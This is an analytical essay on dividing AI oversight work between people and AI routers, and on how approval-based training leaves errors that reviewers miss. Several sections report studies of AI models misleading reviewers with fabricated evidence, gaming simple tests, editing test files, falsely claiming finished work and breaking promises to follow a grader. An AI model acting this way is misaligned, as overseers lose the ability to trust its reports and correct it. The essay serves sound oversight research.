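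These totals are sensitive to false alarms, where a reviewer replaces a correct answer with a wrong one, and the table leaves these out. If reviewers did this to 1% of correct answers, having the complementary AI answer everything would lose its advantage, because reviewers see 884 correct answers in that arrangement and only 180 in the routed one. On the 200 hard cases, reviewers who catch 6 of the 20 errors reduce the total number of errors only if they make fewer than 6 of the 180 correct answers wrong, or about 3%. The reviewer who re-solved everything caught 12 of the 20 errors but greatly increased the total.

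Real reviewers may not meet that standard. *EduPanel* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI system that judges teaching videos, in which experts flagged 44% of planted errors and 10% of correct outputs. If every flag reversed the AI's answer, reviewers with these rates would help only where the AI was wrong on more than about 19% of cases. On the 200 hard cases, they would correct 9 wrong answers and reverse 18 right ones. But the experts often did not act on their doubts. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI's output contained a planted error and 17% where it was correct, so an error that a reviewer catches may still go uncorrected.

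The fall in missed AI errors is more certain than the totals. The complementary AI makes only 20 errors on the cases it keeps, so even if reviewers caught none of them, fewer would get through than the 32 that did before. In general, missed errors are certain to fall when the new AI makes fewer errors on its cases than reviewers missed before.

### Hard to solve and hard to catch

The example assumes that reviewers catch fewer errors on cases that people find hard. The optimal rule does not imply this, because it depends on how often the AI and the person are wrong, while catching errors depends on how often the person can tell that the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong on 10% of cases and people working alone are wrong on 40%, people might be right on all of the cases the AI gets wrong, or on none of them. If the errors are independent, people would be right on 60% of those cases.

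The rule ensures that people would be right on at least some of the deferred cases that the AI would get wrong. If the AI would be wrong on 12% of deferred cases and people on 2%, people must be right on at least 10 of every 12 cases the AI would get wrong. Kept cases have no such minimum, because people could make every error the AI makes. Errors on kept cases can therefore be much harder to catch than errors on deferred cases would have been, although the rule doesn't make this inevitable.

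Evidence from AI reviewers supports keeping the two ideas apart. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge one another's answers without seeing the correct ones. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. The judging models were less likely to accept a right answer on harder problems, but their chance of rejecting a wrong one showed no clear trend with difficulty. They tended to work out their own solution and compare, and on hard problems their solutions were often wrong. This is much like the reviewer who re-solves every case and raises more false alarms on the harder ones.

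Judges caught far fewer errors when a stronger model had written the answer. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers written by a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models made obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, while strong ones tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. If people respond in the same way, the example makes the complementary AI look better than it should, because that AI is the stronger of the two on hard cases and might leave subtler errors there. People could then catch fewer than 30% of its errors.

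How far these findings apply to people is uncertain, because the judges were models and difficulty meant difficulty for models. But the endoscopists who reviewed an AI's judgements of bowel growths recovered from far fewer of its errors on clips they had first misjudged themselves. When the task is to judge an image, reviewers may have little way to check the AI's answer other than judging the image themselves.

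### When checking is easier than solving

In other tasks, people can check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that producing an answer means searching through many possibilities, while checking means examining only one. For example, factoring a large number is very hard, but anyone can check two proposed factors by multiplying them. Errors in such cases can be easy to catch even when the cases are human-hard.

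*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows the difference in a more realistic setting. Three of that year's leading models wrote solutions to recent olympiad problems, and mathematicians marked all 1,860 steps as right or wrong. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct. When it judged whole solutions, the average of its accuracy on correct ones and its accuracy on incorrect ones was 78%, where guessing would give 50%. Re-solving the problems would have helped it little, since it so rarely succeeded, but it could still tell good solutions from bad ones fairly well.

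The ability to tell correct steps from wrong ones varied greatly between models. The weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. The two summary scores that Pandit and colleagues give for Llama-3.3-70B imply that it accepted about 98% of the correct steps and rejected only about 10% of the wrong ones. Such a reviewer raises almost no false alarms, so its judgement can seem good if nobody tests it on known errors.

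Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that checking can be harder when a question has many correct answers. Anyone asked for two networks with different structures can draw two with different numbers of links, but judging whether two arbitrary networks differ in structure can be far harder. Checking may also be no easier for plain facts. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites a test on a set of factual questions in which one model was no better at checking answers than at giving them. This makes sense if the model can check only against its memory, whereas a fact-checker can open the cited source.

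Reviewers will probably catch an AI's false positives more often than its false negatives, because a false positive can give them something specific to check. If an AI reports cancer on a slide and marks the place, a pathologist can examine that place, but checking a report that the slide is clear means searching the whole slide again. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 51% of planted false positives and 40% of planted false negatives, although the gap is modest and the task was different.

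A check can be easy for the reviewer and still be unreliable. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a good checker must be sound, take little effort to use, and withstand a system trained to get past it. According to the paper, such checkers exist only where the rules are formal, as in proof-checking software, running programs and games. Human raters can't withstand such a system if the training pressure is strong enough. Any advantage that checking today's answers has over solving the problems may therefore shrink if developers train the AI on what its reviewers accept.

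### What a reviewer may know that the AI does not

A reviewer can also catch errors by having information that the AI lacks. In the deferral model of Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, the experts see information about each case that the router doesn't have when it decides. The paper cites a study of a hotline for reporting child maltreatment, where human reviewers frequently flagged the screening tool's mistaken risk scores as wrong.

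Such a reviewer can help even on cases that the router was right to leave to the AI. The AI makes 20 errors on the 200 hard cases. Suppose that 10 of these patients have a note in their records that settles the diagnosis but that the AI cannot see, and that the AI is wrong about 8 of them. A reviewer who overrules the AI only because of such a note corrects 8 of the 20 errors and adds none, even though the same reviewer might be wrong on 40% of the 200 cases when working alone. The router cannot pick out these 10 patients because it cannot see the notes either, and can only compare how the AI and the reviewer do on average across patients with and without them.

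Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, offer a way to find where this kind of knowledge lies. Their method has two steps:

1. Group the cases so that, within each group, no model of the kind the developer could use has any real power to predict the outcome. To the models, these cases look the same.
2. Within each group, test whether the experts' predictions still vary with the outcome. If they do, the experts are adding something the models cannot.

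They prove that using the experts' predictions in such a group lowers the average squared error by at least 4 × Cov² compared with any of those models, apart from a small term for imperfect grouping. Cov is the covariance between the experts' predictions and the outcomes. Suppose half the patients in a group have a disease and the models cannot tell which half. The best a model can do is give everyone a probability of 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25. If doctors call half the group ill and are right 70% of the time, Cov is 0.1 and the error falls by 0.04, to 0.21.

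In a test on chest X-rays for collapsed lungs, the doctors were no better than the algorithms on average. Yet their judgement improved the prediction for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify these patients in advance. The doctors may have used information the algorithms didn't have, but they could also have had skill that these models had failed to learn. In that case, a better model might remove the doctors' advantage.

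### Routers that work from confidence

The optimal rule requires the true error rates of the person and the AI on each kind of case, and no working router has these rates. Okati and colleagues can calculate the best division on their training data, where they know the correct answers and what people said. For new cases, they have to train another model to imitate that division. Many routers use the AI's confidence in place of the true error rates, either alone or compared with the person's confidence.

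Good confidence estimates do not solve the problem. A source is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right in 80% of the cases where its confidence is 80%, for example. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that any fixed rule for combining the calibrated probabilities of two or more sources into a yes-or-no answer does worse than the least accurate source in some situations, unless the rule in effect always follows the same source.

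Giving each case to whichever of the person and the AI is more confident can produce more errors than using the AI alone, even when both are calibrated. Suppose that on 100 yes-or-no questions the AI is 80% sure of its answer to 60 of them and gets 48 right. On the other 40 it is 55% sure and gets 22 right. The person is 60% sure throughout and gets 60 right, exactly the 60 on which the AI was more confident, and none of the other 40. A router that follows confidence uses the AI for the first 60 and the person for the last 40, and gets 48 right. The AI alone would get 70. A router that used the true error rates for each group would give the first 60 to the person and the last 40 to the AI, and get 82.

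The result about kept cases does not hold when the cases are divided this badly. A reviewer who re-solved the 60 questions the AI kept would have corrected all 12 of its errors without spoiling any correct answers. Whether reviewing kept cases helps or harms therefore depends partly on how good the router is, and finding out requires data on how the person and the AI perform on the same cases.

The theorem's one exception is that it is always safe to follow a calibrated source that is completely certain, because no further information could change its answer. Peng and colleagues suggest letting one party make the decisions while the other steps in only for obvious mistakes. The reviewer with the patient's records works this way. The guarantee doesn't cover a person who is only 95% sure, because someone who is right on 95% of such cases overall may be right on far fewer of the ones where the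 AI disagrees.

Routing by confidence also removes the errors the AI made with low confidence and leaves those it made with high confidence. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied models that decline to answer when their confidence is low. On all five of their datasets, the models became more accurate on average as they declined more cases, but the benefit was uneven across groups. When a model that compares pairs of sentences answered only the half it was most confident about, its error rate fell from 35% to 25% on the worst group of cases and from 23% to 5% on the next-worst. On a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst group fell as the model became more selective.

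The groups in that study are ones where a misleading cue fails. A model may learn to recognise fluid around the lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors use to drain it, and then confidently miss the fluid in untreated patients. These errors are serious, but they need not be on cases that are hard for humans, and a radiologist who examines such an X-ray may well see the fluid. A confidence router can therefore leave errors that a reviewer can catch, as long as the reviewer looks at the image and doesn't skip it because the AI is confident.

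Jones and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they trained models to be about equally accurate on every group before declining any cases, letting the models decline cases improved accuracy on all the groups. This training method requires knowing which group each training example belongs to. A developer with enough human answers could in principle treat the cases that people find hard as one of the groups.

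### When errors do not gather on human-hard cases

Even a perfect router needs certain conditions to concentrate the AI's errors on cases that people find hard. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) help identify these conditions in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*. They divide cases into types and assume that the team's error on each type lies between the person's and the AI's. They show that a team can have a lower overall error than either member even when the same type of case is harder for both, as blurred images might be.

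In one of their examples, the person's average error, measured in grades of disease severity, is 1.48 on the type of case that people find harder and 0.02 on the easier type. The AI's average errors are 0.53 and 0.47, respectively. If the two types are equally common, a perfect router gives the harder type to the AI and the easier type to the person, and about 96% of the remaining error is then on the harder type. The remaining error is most concentrated when the person is nearly perfect on one type and poor on the other, and the AI is mediocre on both.

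The concentration is weaker if the AI is better than people on every type of case. Donahue and colleagues prove that, under their assumption about the range of the team's error, the team cannot then beat the AI, so the optimal router leaves every case to the AI. In the 1,000-case example, an AI that erred on 1% of easy cases and 10% of hard ones would make 28 errors, and reviewers would miss about 15. The complementary AI with routing leaves nearly the same number of missed errors, but reviewers catch 47% of the errors here instead of 30%, because the easy cases add some errors that they catch.

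The assumption about the team's error rules out reviewers whose knowledge or method of checking lets them and the AI do better together than either could alone on the same type of case. The reviewers in the 1,000-case example break this assumption, since on easy cases their review brings the ordinary AI's error rate below their own. Where review works this way, people can still improve on an AI that outperforms them on every type of case.

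If the AI is even worse than people on the cases people find hard, most of the remaining errors are instead human ones. Suppose the AI errs on 50% of the hard cases and 1% of the easy ones. The router then gives the AI the easy cases, where it makes 8 errors and reviewers catch about 7. People answer the hard cases and get 80 of them wrong, and nobody reviews their answers.

The division also affects who benefits. Donahue and colleagues prove that if the team beats both its members, its error cannot be lower than the unaided person's on every type of case. A perfect router makes no type of case worse, because the cases left to the person are judged as well as before and those given to the AI are judged better. An imperfect combination does make some worse. In another of their examples, the average error falls from 1.15 to 0.44 on one type of patient but rises from 0.35 to 0.46 on the other,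 because the doctor gives some weight to the AI on patients the doctor would have judged better alone.

Finally, if the AI makes no errors on the hard cases, a reviewer has none to catch there and can only do harm, since any answer the reviewer changes was correct. But this is hard to confirm. The jointly trained model for lymph-node slides made no errors in the region where pathologists were weakest, but that region had only about 13 slides, so the model's true error rate there could have been as high as 20%.

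## What changes when human approval or human labels stand in for the truth

An expert with unlimited time had diagnosed the lymph-node slides, and without those diagnoses the model could not have learned from the slides that pathologists misread. Learning to defer needs a true answer for every training case, and for many tasks nobody has one. Developers then either use human answers as labels or ask people whether they approve of the model's answers. Both practices build human errors into the standard for a correct answer, but they affect the model's errors differently.

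### When the person's own answer is the label

Mozannar and Sontag scored crowdworkers against published image labels and found them right on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses. A router can use that difference to decide which images to defer to a person. But if the person's own answer is used as the label, the person scores 100% on both, and the system can reach zero error by deferring every image.

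Penalizing each consultation prevents this, but the AI then keeps the cases where people are most predictable, even if they are wrong. With a penalty of c, it keeps a case when its chance of disagreeing with the person is below c. If c is 5 percentage points, it keeps the cases where it can predict the person's answer more than 95% of the time. If pathologists nearly always mistake a rare cancer for harmless inflammation, the system will keep those slides, repeat the mistake and score almost perfectly against the pathologists' labels.

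A deferral system in effect scores people against their own judgments when the same people label the training cases and answer the deferred ones. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) gives the example of a company that trains a hiring system on its employees' decisions and later refers difficult applicants to the same employees. The system's combined decision serves as the label, and each training step gives more weight to whoever agreed with it. Suppose 80% of the employees judge one group of applicants perfectly but can only guess about another, while the other 20% judge the second group perfectly but can only guess about the first. If the system starts by picking an employee at random, it judges 90% of the first group correctly and 60% of the second. The paper proves that further training of this kind does not narrow the gap.

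Its remedy is to start from prior knowledge of which employees suit which applicants, so that the first labels come mostly from people who judge those cases well. This works only if some people lack the blind spot and can be identified before any true labels exist.

### When a panel shares a blind spot

Developers often collect several answers to each case and use the majority as the label. This works well when people's errors are independent. If five readers are each wrong on a random 20% of slides, the majority is wrong on about 6%. If all five misread the same 20%, the majority is also wrong on 20%, and adding more readers with the same weakness doesn't help. Voting can even increase the error rate, because on slides where each reader is independently wrong 60% of the time, the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time.

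Scoring a model against human labels also hides the errors it shares with the labelers. If a panel misreads 10 slides out of 100, a model that diagnoses all 100 correctly disagrees with 10 labels and appears 90% accurate, while a model that copies the panel's mistakes appears perfect. Training the first model on these labels would make it less accurate.

The complementary training method used on the lymph-node slides gives less weight to examples on which the person agrees with the ground truth. If the panel's shared misreadings are the ground truth, its members agree with them, so training gives less weight to the slides that people find hardest, as if people handled them well. The system may send such a slide to a person, who misreads it, or keep it and repeat the misreading. Either way, the answer is scored as correct.

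High agreement between raters does not rule out a shared error. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose learning from experts' decisions where the experts are consistent and from recorded outcomes elsewhere. They warn that experts may be consistent because they share a mistaken belief, and that the recorded data alone cannot show whether they do. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) explains that many methods for handling unreliable labels treat disagreement between raters as noise to overcome. A shared error produces no disagreement, but some of these methods also correct the labels with a small set of clean ones, which can help, provided the clean labels come from a better source than the panel.

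It is often unclear whether people who rate chatbot answers even agree with one another. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found most of the major papers on training from human feedback gave no figures for agreement between raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in one collection of ratings had received scores across the entire scale. To the extent that this variation is random, it averages out over many ratings, but a mistake that raters share remains however many ratings developers collect.

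### Which errors approval removes

Developers who train chatbots on human ratings usually first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model rates highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. If raters miss an error, the wrong answer can be rewarded as much as a correct one.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple case in which raters watched flat images of a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer instead of towards the object, because the raters couldn't tell the difference.

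Training a model on human approval shifts its remaining errors toward the types reviewers tend to miss. In an invented example, a model makes 100 errors of a type that reviewers catch 80% of the time and 100 of a type they catch 20% of the time. Each round of training removes the errors that reviewers catch, so the first round leaves 20 errors of the first type and 80 of the second.

| Stage | Easier to catch | Harder to catch | Share that is harder to catch | Errors another review would miss |
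|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| After one round | 20 | 80 | 80% | 68 |
| After two rounds | 4 | 64 | 94% | 52 |

In each round, 80% of the harder errors survive but only 20% of the easier ones, so the ratio of harder to easier errors grows fourfold. The overall catch rate falls from 50% to 32% and then 24%. This happens even if nobody tries to deceive the reviewers and the model has no information about them.

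The example assumes that catch rates stay fixed, that reviewers get a new chance to catch each remaining error in every round, and that training replaces each caught error with a correct answer and changes nothing else. If reviewers always miss the same errors, the second round removes nothing and the harder type's share stays at 80%. If correcting the caught errors also teaches the model to avoid similar ones that reviewers missed, the harder type shrinks faster than the table shows.

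The assumption about replacements matters most, because under it the errors become harder to catch but fewer escape. A model rewarded for passing review might instead replace a caught error with a more convincing one. If more than 40 of the 100 errors caught in the first round were replaced by errors of the harder type, reviewers would miss more errors in the next round than they did before training. Approval can therefore make the remaining errors harder to find without making the system more dangerous. Showing that it does more harm than good requires evidence that training creates convincing errors as well as leaving existing ones in place.

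Complementary training on true labels has the opposite effect, because it penalises a wrong answer whether or not a reviewer would notice it. Suppose it removes 80% of the harder errors and 20% of the easier ones. The model still makes 100 errors, as it does after one round of approval, but reviewers would miss only 32 of them instead of 68. This comparison assumes that the errors people find hard to catch are on the cases people find hard to judge, which are the main target of the training.

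### The argument about automated alignment research

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply this reasoning to AI safety research itself. The authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, and they examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to decide whether the next generation is safe. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming either, and argue that the assessment could still be badly wrong:

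1. Researchers cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge what the results imply.
2. These judgements have no clear criteria, and people make systematic mistakes in them.
3. Training agents on human feedback therefore rewards some wrong conclusions, and human reviewers are likely to pass the same conclusions later.
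4. In most sciences, later results expose such errors. Here, the first sign of one could be the behaviour of a dangerous model already in use.

Human researchers also make mistakes at these tasks, but the paper gives five reasons why AI agents' mistakes would be harder to find. Only one of these, optimisation pressure, depends on training for approval. The paper argues that this pressure will concentrate errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, which is the effect in the table. This follows almost automatically if reviewers catch some types of error more often than others and training removes what they catch. Human researchers face a weaker version of the effect, since they also write for reviewers. The paper also suggests that AI research might contain more errors after review than human research does. Selection alone does not establish this, because the agents would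 have to start with more errors or learn to produce convincing ones.

Unfamiliar mistakes would be a problem even if the training labels were perfect. The paper's example is an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to check for it. But unfamiliarity can also help reviewers, because people can catch errors they would not make themselves. Once they know about a mistake like this one, they can look for it every time. Researchers could plant AI and human mistakes in the same material to test whether the AI ones are harder to catch.

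Correlated outputs affect what reviewers can conclude from many studies, even if each study is sound. If ten papers each had an independent 20% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. If they all depend on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is at least 10%. Human researchers share assumptions too, but agents may also share weights, training data and a reward model. Using different models would reduce the problem but not remove it, because developers train them on much of the same material. Of the five reasons, this one is the hardest to address by reviewing individual papers more carefully.

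More research means more errors in total and less time to check each paper. Haste may not lower the share of errors that people catch, since time pressure did not lead experts to abandon correct estimates more often in the tumour-cell experiment. The developer also has some control over the volume, because a safety assessment need not rely on more research than people can check. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a body of work into a few new results for people to review. But they note that letting an agent select the key papers means trusting its judgement about which ones matter.

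Finally, some arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow. Reviewers would then have little chance of finding an error, no matter how the developers had trained the agent. Proof-checking software would seldom help, because judgements about how a model will behave in use are rarely formal. This problem concerns future systems, and there is little evidence about it today.

The paper reports no new experiments. It cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing its task in 29% of attempts. These figures show that agents sometimes present failed work as success. But the testers caught these failures, so the figures do not measure how many others go undetected.

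### Experiments with human reviewers

Selection by human approval can favor errors only if reviewers miss them, and there is good evidence that they do. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

The evidence that approval training makes reviewers worse is weaker. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on a reward that stood in for human approval, then asked people to judge answers from before and after training. Thirty-five people judged answers to questions about long stories, with three minutes for each question. Ten students judged solutions to programming problems, with ten minutes for each program, and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether the work they were judging came from before or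 after training.

People accepted the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. The table shows the percentage of all judgements that were wrong, and the percentage of errors people caught on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training. "Not sure" counts as catching the error.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before | Wrong judgements, after | Catch rate, before | Catch rate, after |
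|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9 | 58.5 | 59.0 | 34.9 |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8 | 48.2 | 53.3 | 29.8 |
| Programming | 31.3 | 45.7 | 70.4 | 52.1 |

The catch rate fell because the wrong answers had become more convincing. The disappearance of easy errors can't explain the fall, since the problems were the same in both cases. On the questions, the trained models argued more consistently and fabricated evidence more convincingly. In programming, training rewarded models for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. One program from a trained model passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

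*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later cast doubt on the cause. Chandna and colleagues examined the code and found that the reward models scoring answers to questions about a story never received the story. The model being trained received only the story's opening, which in about 86–88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer. Neither model usually had the information needed to distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one, so training could do little except make answers sound better. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation.

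Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general reward model with the full story, a newer language model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no reward hacking, which here means reward going up while accuracy goes down. When they cut the stories short again, keeping the other changes, reward hacking did not return, although the model learned little beyond guessing. The newer model or the written reasoning must explain part of the difference. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two systems, and they accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

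The human judgements in the original study still show that people found those models' wrong answers more convincing after training, but they are weak evidence that ordinary approval training has this effect. Together, the two studies suggest that the result depends on what the source of approval can detect. Training made answers more accurate when the reward model could check them against the story, but rewarded plausibility when the reward model did not have the story. Research that people cannot judge well may resemble the second situation, so the original result is still relevant to the argument about automated alignment, even though its set-up was a poor model of normal practice.

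### Models that side with their grader

A model may also learn about the grader, the process that scores its outputs in training, and aim to satisfy it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards one thing and the developer wants another, and a second copy on documents with the two swapped. If each copy does what it believes the grader rewards, the model is putting the grader's rewards ahead of the developer's wishes.

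They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of one training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needs the tool to finish its task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. When it believed the reverse, it broke the promise 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had also broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so its behaviour changed mainly because of the belief that the grader rewarded honesty.

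The same trend appeared in coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the tendency to follow the grader rose during training, while the tendency to favour users over developers, or the reverse, changed comparatively little.

The earlier example assumes fixed catch rates, with errors surviving because reviewers happen to miss them. These results suggest that assumption may not hold, because a model that forms beliefs about its grader could adapt when the grader changes. Errors that reviewers have learned to catch might then be replaced by errors they have not learned to catch. The evidence for this is indirect, because the study used an automated grader and did not test whether people could spot the model's errors. It also comes from a single training run and mostly short programming tasks.

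### Training on outcomes instead of approval

One response is to reward correct answers, whether or not people approve of them. Wen and colleagues tried this as a check on their method. Accuracy rose, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often than after approval training. On the story questions, people often said they were unsure, because the model had no incentive to explain its answers well.

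Recorded outcomes can also miss part of the truth. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a hotline for reports of child maltreatment, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The models that advise them predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from home, but a child can be at risk and need help without being removed. Some outcomes are also known only if a person makes a particular decision. If the call worker decides against a home visit, nobody learns what it would have found. If experts consistently dismiss a certain kind of case, it has no recorded outcomes, so a model trained on outcomes has no data on cases that the experts may all be misjudging.

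Verifiable rewards remove the rater's misjudgements, but a model can still gain by passing the check without doing the task. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on programming tasks by rewarding them for passing automatic tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues found that this training also made the models follow the grader's preferences more. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

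Another proposal is to train AI on tasks that people can check and rely on its skill carrying over to tasks they cannot. Bowkis and colleagues object that developers could not confirm this without some way to judge the harder tasks. They do not accept good writing by AI as evidence that skills carry over, because people can judge writing well enough to train AI on it directly.

Developers can also try to make approval more accurate by choosing better judges or using methods such as debate between AI systems. In the example with two types of error, raising the catch rate for the harder type from 20% to 50% would leave 50 of those errors after one round instead of 80, and another review would miss 29 errors of both types combined instead of 68. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing such methods with non-experts on problems that only experts can judge, then using the experts' answers to identify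 the errors the non-experts missed.

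## Experiments that divide oversight tasks between people and AI

Three studies have divided oversight work between people and AI on tasks with known answers, so the researchers could count the errors of both. Rishub Jain is first author of the earliest study and led the other two. In each, an AI and a group of people judged the same items separately, and a router then picked which judgement to use. Because people also judged the items the router left to the AI, the researchers can check which of the AI's remaining errors people would have avoided. Each study also gave some raters help from an AI to see whether they became better at correcting it.

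### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

Jain and colleagues tested the fact-checker that rates sentences written by Gemini. The fact-checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence on each, quotes relevant passages, explains what they imply and gives a verdict. A sentence passes only if every claim in it is accurate. The human raters came from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants, and did their own online research. The ground truth was the majority verdict of three raters from a separate pool trained in fact-checking.

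The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of the Prolific raters was right on 80.6%. The router sent people the 280 sentences on which no more than 62% of the AI's runs agreed. People were right on 71.3% of those sentences and the AI on 60.5%, so using the people's answers for them raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when raters could see evidence the AI had collected but not its conclusions. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to test the router, so the results may slightly overstate its accuracy.

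These percentages also show where the remaining errors are. The counts below are a calculation from the published figures, rounded to whole sentences.

| | Sentences | Errors by the AI alone | Errors after routing, unassisted people | Errors after routing, people with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the AI | 1,638 | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Deferred to people | 280 | 111 | 80 | 43 |
| Total | 1,918 | 236 | 205 | 168 |

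The AI made 125 errors on the sentences it kept, more than it made on those it deferred. Its error rate on kept sentences was only about 8%, but it kept nearly six times as many sentences as it deferred. No person would see these errors in the finished system. They make up 61% of all remaining errors with unassisted raters and 74% with the better assistance, and improving the raters further could only increase that share. Even if people had judged all 280 deferred sentences perfectly, the system would still have been wrong on 6.5% of the full set.

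Jain and colleagues do not report how many of the 125 errors people would have caught, although raters judged all 1,918 sentences in the first round of the experiment. We cannot work this out from the overall figures. People made roughly 290 errors on the kept sentences, or about 210 using the higher accuracy of 84.7% that the appendix gives for the same raters. In either case, those errors could include all of the AI's errors or none of them.

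In a later round, individual raters working alone were right on 61.5% of the deferred sentences that the AI got wrong. At that rate, they would have been right on about 77 of the 125 kept sentences that it got wrong. The true number could be lower if misleading sources caused the AI's confident errors, or higher if kept sentences were generally easier to check. Even so, having people re-solve all the kept sentences would have added more errors than it removed.

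### What to show the raters

A second round tested different kinds of assistance. Jain and colleagues divided raters into ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked unassisted, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives individual raters' accuracy, in percent, on the 280 deferred sentences. The 45% was calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | AI right | AI wrong | All |
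|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3 | 61.5 | 67.3 |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 | 73.3 |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86 | about 45 | 69.8 |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and much worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. These effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Raters who saw only the evidence were more accurate than unassisted raters when the AI was right and no less accurate when it was wrong. This was the only form of assistance that significantly improved accuracy. The AI can reach a wrong verdict from sound quotations, and a rater who reads the quotations without the verdict can draw a better conclusion.

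Assisted raters trusted the AI too much even though they were all warned that it could be wrong. Adding its confidence score to the full output did not make them harder to mislead. A bonus for accuracy, worth an hour's pay, made unassisted raters somewhat better on the sentences the AI got wrong, but raters who saw its verdicts still did much worse on those sentences.

One group of raters saw two AI arguments, one for each verdict. This is a simple form of debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. The arguments neither misled nor helped the raters. It was a weak test of debate, because nobody had trained the model to argue both sides, and because these raters had twice as much text to read as any other group and many may have ignored it.

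The benefit of showing evidence did not last. The 91.3% result came from a round open to people who had already taken part, while the 89.3% came from the first round, so the difference includes the effect of practice. In a third round, individual raters working alone were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. Routing with these practised raters reached 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence. On the deferred sentences, showing the AI's full output now reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

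An assistant that helps new raters may therefore be useless or harmful to experienced ones, so developers would have to keep testing it as their raters improve. They may also need to keep testing the threshold, since raters can usefully take on more cases as they become more accurate. In the third round, however, the best threshold never rose above 75%, so most sentences still went to the AI.

### A wider range of tasks

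Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether the gain carried over to other tasks. They assembled 1,886 items from nine existing collections, including graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles, questions about long stories, factual questions that need a web search, and transcripts in which an AI assistant may be deceiving someone. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times. About 420 people recruited through Prolific, who had experience evaluating AI but were not experts in the subjects, supplied three to five answers per item.

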